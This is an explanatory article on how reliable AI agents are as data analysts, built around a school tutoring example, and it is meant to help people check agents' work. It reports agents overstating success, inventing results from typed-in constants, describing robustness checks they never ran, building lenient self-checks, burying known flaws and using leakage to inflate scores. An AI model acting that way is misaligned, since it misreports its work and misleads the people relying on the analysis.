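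These figures do not mean that 86% of the analyses were correct. Like the raters in the football project, the reviewers saw only summaries of the method, not the code. Before the AI review, another AI had checked each final script and corrected its calculation of uncertainty where necessary. The reviewers were also asked only whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate, which is a lenient test. Even so, the human reviewers did not agree closely with one another. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

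The reviews show that asking an expert to look over a report is a weak check against steering. If a head teacher took one of these reports to a statistician, the statistician would probably find nothing badly wrong with it, and might also approve a report with the opposite conclusion.

Such a report took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 to produce. Fitting a hundred models is tedious for human analysts, which puts some limit on how far they search. Agents remove most of that limit, but they can also keep a complete list of what they tried. Miao and colleagues use such lists to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives.

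### Why a belief mattered in one experiment and hardly at all in two others

Three of the experiments tested a stated belief with no request for a particular answer.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 in a repeat |
| Comparison | Believing and sceptical | Anti-immigration and no stated belief | Two opposing beliefs |
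| Reminders of the belief | None | None | Every round |
| Written plan before any results | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Models to fit | Agent's choice | Agent's choice | 100, then select one |
| Effect of the belief | Modest | No clear change | Gaps on all four questions |

The subject cannot explain the difference, since Alizadeh and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both used the immigration question and data from the same international survey. Freedom to choose the estimand does not explain it either, because the gap between the camps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance. The gap also appeared with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. However, the newer models that Alizadeh and colleagues used may be harder to steer.

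The way the agents worked seems a better explanation. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan before running anything, follow it and document any departures. They also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect. An agent committed to a plan has fewer chances to react to a disappointing estimate. The agents in the ten-round experiment had nine chances to change their approach after seeing results, and could then choose a favourite. The two camps started out almost level, so the belief had little effect until the agents had results to react to.

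The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues told each agent to approach the evidence from its political perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible, and they reminded it of that perspective every round. Bertran and colleagues used an enthusiastic believing prompt, but it also instructed the agent to keep to sound practice and be open about how strong the support was. These differences may matter a good deal, because Bertran and colleagues' agents could also explore before reporting, yet the believing prompt had only a modest effect on them.

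Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Two opposing camps will usually be further apart than one camp and a neutral group. With only 20 runs per prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect. Claude Code's rise from two supportive verdicts to five is compatible with either no effect or a real one.

No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so the explanation is partly a guess. The safest reading is that mentioning a belief once, in a request that also demands a plan, probably has little effect, but a belief that remains present through a long series of attempts can have much more. Unfortunately, many people work with an agent this way, looking at a result and then asking for another version.

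### Wording the tutoring question

A head teacher might write this without meaning to influence anything:

> We put a lot of money into tutoring this year, and the staff are convinced it has made a real difference. Please analyse the attached results and show the governors how much it helped.

The request contains a belief, a reason to want good news and an instruction to show a benefit. The evidence so far suggests that the instruction is the most dangerous of the three. The request also does not specify exactly what to estimate, so an agent could drop the people who left and report 3 points instead of 1.

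A neutral version could read:

> The attached file covers 200 pupils, 100 of whom drew a tutoring place by lot. Estimate how much the offer of a place raised or lowered pupils' gains over the year, if at all. Count everyone who drew a place as tutored, including those who left partway. A gain of −99 means the pupil missed the final test. An effect below 2 points would not justify the cost. Before calculating any results, write down your method and what would count as "tutoring worked". Apply that rule in your conclusion, and list any departures from the plan.

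This is longer because it keeps what the user knows about the data while leaving out what they hope to find. The agent needs to know what −99 means and which pupils to count. The 2-point threshold is also useful, because it sets a standard before anyone has seen the answer. The agent doesn't need to know which answer the staff expect, who will be disappointed or what the school has already told parents. The user should also leave out requests for the "strongest" or "most convincing" result, and any encouragement to keep trying until something turns up.

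Later messages need the same care. If the first answer is +1, a head teacher may ask the agent to check for mistakes. If it is +3, the head teacher may just say thank you. Either message is harmless by itself, but the result is that only the unwelcome answer gets another round of analysis. Bertran and colleagues warn that repeated encouragement can steer conclusions substantially. A simple precaution is to decide on the follow-up questions before seeing the result and ask them whatever the answer is. If the head teacher has already expressed hope for a particular answer, starting a new conversation with the neutral request takes little effort.

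Allen and Peterson suggest testing for steering by asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The school would need two more runs, one asking the agent to show that tutoring helped and one asking it to show that tutoring did not. If the conclusion changes with the wording, the user knows not to rely on it. If all three runs agree, the wording probably isn't driving the result, but all three could still have included the −99s in the average.

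People who receive an analysis that someone else commissioned can ask to see the request. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who reports an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. The prompts are the most useful of the three for a non-programmer because they are in ordinary language. A school governor who can't read code would still notice the words "show the governors how much it helped". The governor should ask for the whole conversation, because a later message may steer the agent even if the opening request is neutral.

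## What errors do agents make, and how often?

A neutral request removes one source of error, but the agent may still write code that doesn't do what its plan describes. The rate of these coding errors changes quickly as new models come out, so each figure below includes the model and date.

### One hospital's data, analysed 18 times

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the analysis from a published study of 7,802 eyes. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated the eyes for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers had the study's original data, code and results to compare with the agent's work. They ran the agent 18 times between February and July 2026. It received a detailed plan in nine runs and only the aims in the other nine, for which it wrote its own plan.

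Seventeen runs produced results, and the agent did some parts well. All nine of its plans named the right kind of statistical model, and every completed run found that half the eyes reached good vision (70 letters on a standard eye chart) within just over two years.

The number of eyes was less reliable. The original analysis of this outcome included 5,978, but seven of the nine runs with self-written plans included only 5,794. In six of them, the researchers traced the gap to a "strict inequality", which is easier to see in the school example:

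1. The head teacher asks about pupils who attended at least 10 tutoring sessions.
2. The agent writes a filter that keeps pupils with more than 10 sessions. In code, the difference is `> 10` instead of `>= 10`.
3. The program drops everyone who attended exactly 10. Both filters are valid code, so no error message appears.
4. The report gives a result for the remaining pupils, with a sample size that looks perfectly normal.

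At Moorfields the slip removed 184 eyes, about 3%, and hardly changed the main results. It could distort the school's results far more if 10 sessions were the standard course, because the filter would then drop most of the pupils who completed the course. Stating the boundary explicitly seems to help, since seven of the eight completed runs with the detailed plan included the right number of eyes.

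Those runs had a different problem, in the formula. The main result was a hazard ratio, which compares how fast two groups reach an outcome. In the original study it was 1.434, so eyes that started with vision five letters better were reaching the 70-letter target at a rate about 43% higher. To calculate it, the analyst lists the columns that the model should take into account. The detailed plan told the agent to leave out the number of injections and explained why. (One difficulty with such a count is that it grows over time. Eyes that are slow to improve collect more injections, so the count partly records the outcome.)

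The agent arranged the data as the plan described, but often put the injection count into the formula anyway. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which roughly halved the apparent advantage of better starting vision. Three of those four runs had the correct number of eyes, and none of the four ratios looks absurd.

### Good plans, wrong code

The two best plans the agent wrote for itself led to the worst code. One excluded the injection count, but the code included it. The other called for measuring vision in steps of five letters, but the code treated vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent fixed the code and reported the new result without mentioning the crash. Its vaguest plan produced the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

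Nine plans are too few to show that planning makes no difference. But *CausalDS* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect published in July, found a similar gap in other models. On its harder exam, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked near the top on questions they could answer from a description of the situation, but among the weakest on questions that required the data files. A head teacher who finds an agent's plan sensible has therefore learned little about the code.

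Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the boundary error either, because all three runs in Claude Code with self-written plans and all three in the ordinary chat window included the same number of eyes, 5,794.

The researchers also graded the agent's 17 written summaries. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor issues and two had clinically meaningful errors. In one, the agent declared a drug superior for reaching good vision, although the original study had found no such difference. In the other, it reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. A coding error had reversed the direction of the effect, but the agent called the result paradoxical and wrote it up confidently.

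The original study is an imperfect answer key because later tests showed that its model violated some of its statistical assumptions. The agent never tested those assumptions unprompted, but it did so in 17 of 18 new attempts when the researchers explicitly asked. The data were also already clean, so the agent never had to handle anything like the −99s in the school's data.

### When a better score means a worse analysis

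Agents also build models that predict outcomes, such as which customers will leave. The usual measure of success is accuracy, and a common error called data leakage raises it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as giving a model, during development, information that would be unavailable when it makes real predictions.

Suppose the head teacher wants to know each September which pupils are likely to drop out of tutoring. The agent builds a model from last year's 100 tutored pupils, 20 of whom dropped out.

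| What the model uses | Correct on last year's pupils | Works in September? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it predicts that everyone will stay | 80% | Yes, but identifies nobody |
| Starting score and earlier attendance | 84% | Yes |
| The same, plus total tutoring sessions attended | 100% | No |

Pupils who left attended fewer sessions, so the attendance column reveals who left, but in September that column is empty. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, describes a real medical model that had a similar flaw because its inputs included whether a patient had been prescribed antibiotics.

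Leakage can also come through the test itself. Analysts normally hold back some rows to check a finished model. A model that guesses at random whether each of 10 held-back pupils left has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the agent tries 50 such models on the same 10 pupils and keeps the best, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is about 94%. The head teacher would then read that the model is at least 80% accurate, even though its predictions are random.

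*Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), SnipVote's AI-written digest of an October paper, reports on agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks. Most solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy scores. The digest gives no percentages.

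An agent that has to raise a model's score, and also chooses the columns and runs the test, can do so through leakage, which means letting the model use information that gives away the answer. *LeakBench* (2026) found that clinical modelling agents can do this while improving the measure they were asked to optimise. People make the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers across 17 fields.

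### 135 papers by nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, carrying out whole research projects. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, on subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each project, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with its code and logs.

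The judge found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers. Many had more than one.

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-back test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |
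| The paper misreported results for the method it was meant to improve on | 15 |
| Numbers typed into the code appeared as calculated results | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra had defects in four of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in nine and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, had defects in all 15. Astra's low figure calls for some caution because Astra was also the judge.

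An agent can check its own work and still miss a gap. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then built a completeness check from that same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The researchers inspected 64 of the submissions by hand and found overly lenient self-checking of some kind in 58.

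These projects are much harder than a question about tutoring, so the rate of 114 out of 135 doesn't predict what the school will see. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) also found mismatches between method and code, in 72% of 800 runs by eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those runs were research projects too, so the same limit applies.

### High benchmark scores without the data

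Agents can score much higher on tests that grade only the final answer than on tests that also check how they respond to changes in the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly on 18 biology data-analysis tasks. They still answered 83% correctly after the researchers removed the data. The researchers also altered the data to support a different answer. The success rate fell to 41% when agents had to answer correctly and also respond properly to both changes.

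An agent may know enough biology to guess what a dataset will show, but it has no such knowledge of one school's tutoring results, so the 95% is weak evidence of how well it would handle them. A plausible answer also doesn't prove that the agent used the file.

A low score can be just as hard to interpret. On *DSAgentBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 57% of tasks, the best result among 15 models, while every open-source agent scored below 1%. The benchmark requires agents to operate a real computer environment, and many failed at handling the tools. An agent that cannot use the software will usually leave the user without a result, which is much easier to notice than a wrong hazard ratio.

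### Which errors leave a trace?

Anyone who knows the subject can spot some of these errors, but the user can find others only by having something to compare the report with.

| Error | Visible in the report alone? | Visible with other material? |
|---|---|---|
| Better starting vision appears to shorten good vision | Yes, to someone who knows eye disease | – |
| A model predicts dropout perfectly | Yes, the score is too good | – |
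| Total sessions help to predict dropout in September | Only if the report lists the columns used | Yes, in a list of the model's inputs |
| A filter drops 184 eyes | No | Yes, if the user counts the eligible rows |
| The injection count is in the formula | Usually not | Often, as an extra line in the logged results |
| Four planned experiments never ran | No | Yes, by comparing the plan with the log |
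| The agent chose the best of 50 models on the test rows | No, if the report shows only the winner | Perhaps, in a complete log |

*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes human researchers who got perfect scores when predicting which engineering students would drop out. The scores made them suspicious, and they found leakage. After they removed it, the score fell to about 0.94 out of 1. If leakage had only raised a score from 0.80 to 0.86, probably nobody would have looked for it.

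Reading only the report is a poor way to find errors. In the leakage cases that Kapoor and Narayanan examined closely, reading the papers could not have revealed any of the errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in AI-run research. Audits based only on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on the balanced test set. When the audits also used the working files, they were right 81.5% of the time.

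### Why nobody should average these rates

The figures don't give a single error rate for AI agents because they count different things. Even for the same papers, the rate depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5's 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* failed about 10% of the individual integrity checks, but 73% of the papers failed at least one check, and 40% failed more than one check in ten.

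The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 405 normal-looking wrong results that Yan and colleagues found made up 70% of their agent's failed runs, but 38% of all 1,054 tasks. The software around the model affects the rate too. Adding automatic checks that ran while the agent worked cut the number of these results to 289, or 27% of all tasks.

Repeated runs also make errors hard to count. Six of the Moorfields runs contained the same boundary error, which could be counted as six errors or as one repeated error. The studies also used different judges. At Moorfields, people compared the results with a published analysis, while *Into the Unknown* used an AI judge with a long list of conditions.

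An error rate from a single study can go out of date within months. On the same 15 projects, every paper Claude Opus 5 wrote had integrity defects, while its successor, Opus 5.5, wrote four papers without any.

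## Do agents disclose what they changed?

A user who cannot read code depends on the agent's report to learn about failed steps and changes of method. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with the logs of the work they described. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

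These agents were building and repairing software rather than analysing data, and the developers they worked for had chosen to share their logs publicly. The 37% therefore does not estimate how often an agent would misreport the tutoring results. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went further than the log could support as "unfaithful", so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true.

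The team separately classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported a change as "Done" after sending it to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
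| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "healthy" because of a check on the older version |

Some claims fell under two headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Users had to notice these claims before anyone could classify them, so subtler claims are probably missing.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work but overstated what it showed. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found problems, and a later check found one. In the school's case, an agent might write "data cleaned and verified" because its cleaning script ran without an error message, even though both −99s were still in the gain column.

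Yang and colleagues also built a detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims (recall), and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (precision). When they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, with 79% precision. The detector's overall score, a macro-F1 of 93.06%, is higher than its recall and precision for unfaithful claims because it averages in the results for faithful claims, which are easier to recognise.

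Comparing an agent's report with its log can still miss a change, however. If the agent drops the 20 pupils who left the tutoring and writes that it analysed the 80 who finished, the report matches the log. To see that the agent changed the analysis, the user also needs a record of what it was supposed to do.

### How invented results get into a file

An agent can also report results that it never calculated. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked agents to reproduce the numbers in 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch. In several tasks the agents delivered made-up data, and they got there in much the same way each time:

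1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, runs too slowly or fails to settle on an answer.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fills the results file using a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or numbers typed straight into the code.
3. The finished file has the format the task asked for, so someone who opens only that file has little reason to suspect it.

In one condensed-matter physics task, the agent wrote most of the simulation, but a central stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts for the figures drew smooth decay curves from constants the agent had typed in, without using the simulation at all. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

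The instructions had banned typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an agent follows such a ban less and less as it writes, runs and repairs code over a long session, until it is working mainly to produce files in the right format. They call this "instruction drift". The explanation fits the order of events, but it is their interpretation of the runs, not an experimental result.

The March 2026 test has no reported rate of fabrication, and its best agent used GPT-5.3-Codex, which newer models have since replaced. Stronger systems may invent results much less often than they exaggerate them. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which covered 100 research tasks per model, an AI judge found invented results in 36 runs by Qwen3.7-Max but in only three each by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Claims that went beyond the evidence or left out negative results were common with every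 model, appearing in 78% of all runs.

### A robustness check that no code performed

In one run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a robustness check, which a user might take as a sign of careful work. For this check, the agent had supposedly catalogued 30 statements about the environment in one text and 14 about heredity in the other.

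The agent reported a catalogue that did not exist in the code. It had only written down 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, and had scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 itself. It also reported coding both texts in full, although the log showed that its downloads had been cut short. An AI grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the work full marks.

A head teacher who reads "the result was robust to excluding extreme gains" can't tell from that sentence whether the agent ran the check, because the agent can write it just as easily either way. Yet reports that mention robustness checks, sensitivity analyses and validation inspire more confidence.

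Agents sometimes disclose a problem where few people will see it. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but delivered the report without fixing it. One agent announced in its opening summary that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. Further down, in its self-review, it called the same finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had barely learned anything. A user can ask the agent to put the most serious known problem beside the main result.

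### A plan for the tutoring analysis

Researchers have long used preregistration to guard against undisclosed changes. They publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, so others can compare the finished study with the plan. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for extending this to experiments on agents, in which a search through specifications can become "routine and largely invisible".

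A dated copy of the plan that the agent cannot edit, such as an email to a colleague, is enough for the head teacher, who doesn't need a public registry. It matters more that the plan is final before the agent compares the two groups, because the test results already exist. One way to ensure this is to give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet without the columns that show who had tutoring. The agent can then find the −99s and check that the columns make sense without seeing which choices favour tutoring.

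A usable plan covers at least the following six points.

| Part of the plan | For the tutoring analysis |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average effect of a tutoring place on a pupil's gain over the year, whether or not the pupil stays |
| Sample | All 200 pupils in the draw: 100 with a place, including the 20 who left, and 100 without |
| Exclusions | Only pupils with −99 in the gain column. Expected: two, both without a place, which leaves 100 and 98 |
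| Outcome | The gain column, in test points |
| Model | Average gain with a place minus average gain without one, not adjusted for starting scores, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Decision rule | "Tutoring worked" if the estimate is at least 2 points and the whole interval is above zero. Otherwise, "not shown to work" |

Everything except the model comes from knowledge of the school. The agent can propose and explain a model, as long as it does so before seeing the results. The decision rule needs particular care because agents given leading prompts often left it out of their plans.

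The head teacher then adds some instructions about the report:

> List every departure from this plan, with the reason and the result you would have got without it. Separately, list any choice the plan did not settle. Beside each number in the report, give the line of the execution log where the final calculation printed it. If a step fails, stop and tell me. Do not fill the gap with estimated or typed-in numbers.

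Asking for the result without the departure from the plan shows whether the change mattered. In a good example from psychology, researchers disclosed that they had excluded four participants for a reason not in their plan, and added that including them changed none of the results.

### Which line exposes the missing pupils

Suppose the agent drops the 20 leavers anyway and does not mention it. The head teacher puts the plan, the report and the relevant log lines side by side.

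| | Plan | Report | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a place | 100 | "All tutored pupils" | Line 212: 80 |
| Pupils without a place | 98 | 98 | Line 213: 98 |
| Estimated effect | – | +3 points | Line 240: 3.0 |
| Departures from the plan | – | None | – |

The change is visible in the top row, because the plan specifies a sample of 100 pupils and the log shows 80. The plan has to include that number. If the head teacher had written only "include all tutored pupils", the agent could have taken "tutored" to mean those who finished, and the phrase in the report would have seemed to match the plan. The estimate row shows no discrepancy, because the agent did calculate +3.

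This omission also changes the verdict. The estimate of +3, with an interval entirely above zero, meets the decision rule. Including the leavers lowers the estimate to +1, below the 2-point threshold, so the verdict should be "not shown to work". If the agent had listed the change and both results, the head teacher could have rejected the change.

The links to the log make this comparison practical because the head teacher has to read only a few lines of it. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that, for each important claim, software reports cite the supporting record and state what remains unchecked. They have not tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

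A link shows only that the program printed a number. If an agent types 100 into its code and prints it, the log will show 100. The agent may also link to a real line from an earlier version of the calculation, which is why the instruction specifies the final version. Where possible, the head teacher should therefore get the expected number from another source, such as the school's own list of tutoring places.

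The whole procedure takes about a page of writing and a comparison of a few numbers, and longer if something doesn't match. In the software study, sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time, though half of the cases took less than six minutes.

### How well do people keep to their plans?

Most of the evidence on whether written plans prevent undisclosed changes is about human researchers. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* (Cro, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) examined 101 medical trials in six leading journals. Of these, 89 had a publicly available plan that could be compared with the published analysis of the main outcome.

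| Result of the comparison | Trials |
|---|---|
| No unexplained discrepancy | 22 (25%) |
| At least one unexplained discrepancy | 54 (61%) |
| Impossible to tell from the published description | 13 (15%) |

In 12 trials, the researchers added exclusions that were not in the plan and did not explain them, much like an agent that drops the leavers. Researchers on only two trials explained a change in the published article. Others explained changes in later versions of their plans, which someone reading only the article would not have seen. The count may be too low because many of the plans were dated after the trial had started and could already have contained changes.

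Psychologists have done no better at disclosing changes to their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies from the early years of preregistration in one journal. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the researchers did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12). *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) also found frequent undisclosed departures in a sample of 300 studies.

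Writing a plan therefore does not make people follow it or admit to changing it. In these fields, though, few people compare the plan with the finished work. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. The paper also suggests that some authors may not know they have departed from their plans, because checking is so laborious. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in which only 10% of reviewers or editors discussed how the plan related to the finished manuscript.

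The head teacher has only one page to compare and a strong interest in the answer, and so is in a better position than those reviewers. The evidence from humans supports using a plan that somebody checks, and the plan alone can't be relied on to keep an agent honest.

For longer documents, Cummins and colleagues offer a free tool that finds matching passages in a plan and a paper, shows them side by side and uses an AI model to assess whether they differ. In their invented diabetes trial, it flags that the researchers changed a limit on kidney function from 30 to 45, which a reader could easily miss. Cummins and colleagues are still measuring the tool's accuracy. It compares the plan only with the written paper, so it would not detect the missing pupils if the agent had falsely reported analysing all 100.

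### Choices that the plan leaves open

A plan can also be too vague for readers to tell whether the researchers followed it. Cro and colleagues distinguish changes, where the researchers did something different from the plan, from additions, where the plan had left the choice open. Of the 28 trials with an unexplained discrepancy in who was included in the analysis, 16 had additions. Some of their plans did not mention who would be included, and others gave too little detail or let the analyst decide after seeing the data.

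More detailed plans help, but they don't prevent every unexplained discrepancy. Among trials with a separate statistical analysis plan, 48% had an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 74% of those without one. Careful teams may be more likely both to write such a plan and to follow it, so the plan itself may not account for the whole difference. Van den Akker and colleagues found that more comprehensive templates usually led to better plans, which is a good reason to start from a fixed list of headings instead of a blank page.

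The tutoring plan also leaves open whether to cap extreme gains and how to calculate the confidence interval, so the agent has to list its additional choices. A choice that the plan does settle may still decide the answer. In the eight specifications from earlier, adjusting for starting scores was enough to meet the decision rule, so the head teacher unknowingly decided the verdict by ruling out that adjustment. The plan stops the agent from choosing a model because of the result it gives, but another competent analyst could have written a different plan.

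People may also be tempted to write the "plan" after trying several analyses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a strict safeguard for research in which language models process the data. Researchers settle their method using current models, then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. This reduced p-hacking, but four of the six later models still allowed at least one way to do it. A school could do something similar by choosing its method using this year's results and testing the conclusion on next year's.

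### Departures that the agent does not list

The list of departures comes from the same agent that made them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an experiment in making such self-reports more reliable. The model gives its answer and then a separate "confession" about how well it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation does not reduce the model's reward.

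OpenAI tested a specially trained proof-of-concept model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In an average of 4.4% of cases, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that stayed hidden depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, it would have hidden 22% of its violations; if in half, about 9%. Because the model was specially trained, the result doesn't show how completely an ordinary agent would list what it changed if asked.

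An empty list is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. A list with several entries is more useful, and it shouldn't count against the agent, because some departures from the plan are improvements. For example, if one pupil appears twice in the spreadsheet, removing the duplicate departs from the plan but improves the analysis.

An agent also cannot list a mistake it has not detected. In the Moorfields study, the agent wrote good plans and then wrong code. Expected counts in the plan would have exposed the boundary error but not the unwanted injection count, because a formula can be wrong even when the number of eyes is right.

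## Can a non-programmer find flaws by reading an explanation?

Many users have no written plan to compare the report with, so they read the agent's explanation and judge whether it makes sense. People who can't code find real flaws this way, but they also miss some that could lead them to a bad decision.

### Ten professionals, eight analyses

Virk and Liu ran the most direct test. They first recruited ten non-programmers who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. An AI model had analysed 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an invented TV company. It had completed eight tasks, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales and working out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. Participants read a plain-language account of each analysis and listed its shortcomings.

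To encourage careful reading, the researchers put a highlighted warning on every task that the AI often makes mistakes. They also required participants to restate the method in their own words and paid the top three a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

The ten participants identified 79 flaws between them. About 72% of these involved technical content, so a lack of training did not stop people from criticising the statistics. But many flaws were noticed by only one of them, and participants could not be relied on to find any particular flaw. All ten missed some of the "safety-critical" flaws, those that could lead to an unsound decision if nobody notices them.

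The study had only ten participants and used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that current agents have long overtaken, so it provides little evidence of how often users will meet flaws today. It is more useful as evidence of whether readers notice them. The researchers made this easier than normal in one respect, by checking each explanation against the code and correcting it where necessary. Ordinary users get explanations that nobody has corrected, which may mislead them more. On the other hand, people might find more flaws in an analysis of their own company's data.

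### Why people missed flaws

Participants were better at noticing something wrong than something missing. When the AI explained the peaks in sales without considering holidays, most did not object. When it created new variables to help predict sales, nobody named one that it should have added. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. For example, a head teacher who reads "We compared the average gains of tutored and untutored pupils" has no reason to think about the 20 pupils who left.

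People in marketing know that holidays affect sales, so ignorance can't explain why participants missed the holiday flaw. Virk and Liu conclude that participants struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. In another task, the goal was to maximise sales, and the AI considered only values within the ranges the company had already tried. That ruled out spending more on advertising than ever before, an obvious option even to someone who knows no statistics, but no participant pointed this out.

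Abstract measures of quality also caused trouble. The AI recommended one forecasting model because it had a lower mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales. The figure was about 133,936,095, and few people could judge from it whether the forecasts were any good. Its square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales, so a sales manager could at least compare it with a normal week's sales. Some participants wanted charts or the forecasts themselves instead, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

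Some of the criticisms were mistaken. One participant thought the AI should have used more data to test the model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A user who passes on a complaint like this could make a sound analysis worse.

### Steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because these were hard to spot in paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of an alternative. In a follow-up with 18 people, they split each explanation into separate steps. Half of the explanations each person read also listed two alternatives for every step.

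In the pricing task, the AI was supposed to consider the whole range from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000.

| Form of the explanation | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This was the only flaw that the steps made much easier to find, and it was fairly obvious. Even if the layout made no difference, groups this small would show a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about one time in seven. The follow-up also used newly generated AI answers, so the layout was not the only change.

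People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but people who saw only the steps did better on three others, including the pricing task. Many alternatives were technical, such as a different formula for measuring forecast error, which doesn't much help someone who can't judge the original formula. Where the alternatives did help, the extra flaws people found had little to do with them, so perhaps seeing alternatives prompted more thought. Virk and Liu call this early evidence.

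### Other ways to show the work

Researchers had already tried letting users edit an analysis in steps. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat with two tools that showed the AI's assumptions and let people change them. All 18 participants could program in Python. The researchers chose six tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one, it had to find the top-rated Nivea products but overlooked the brand's sub-brands.

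The participants, who could read the code, felt more in control with the editable tools than with the chat and found checking easier. Yet in 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished while an error remained. They needed 13 hints from the researchers when using the chat, and 10 and 8 when using the two editable tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

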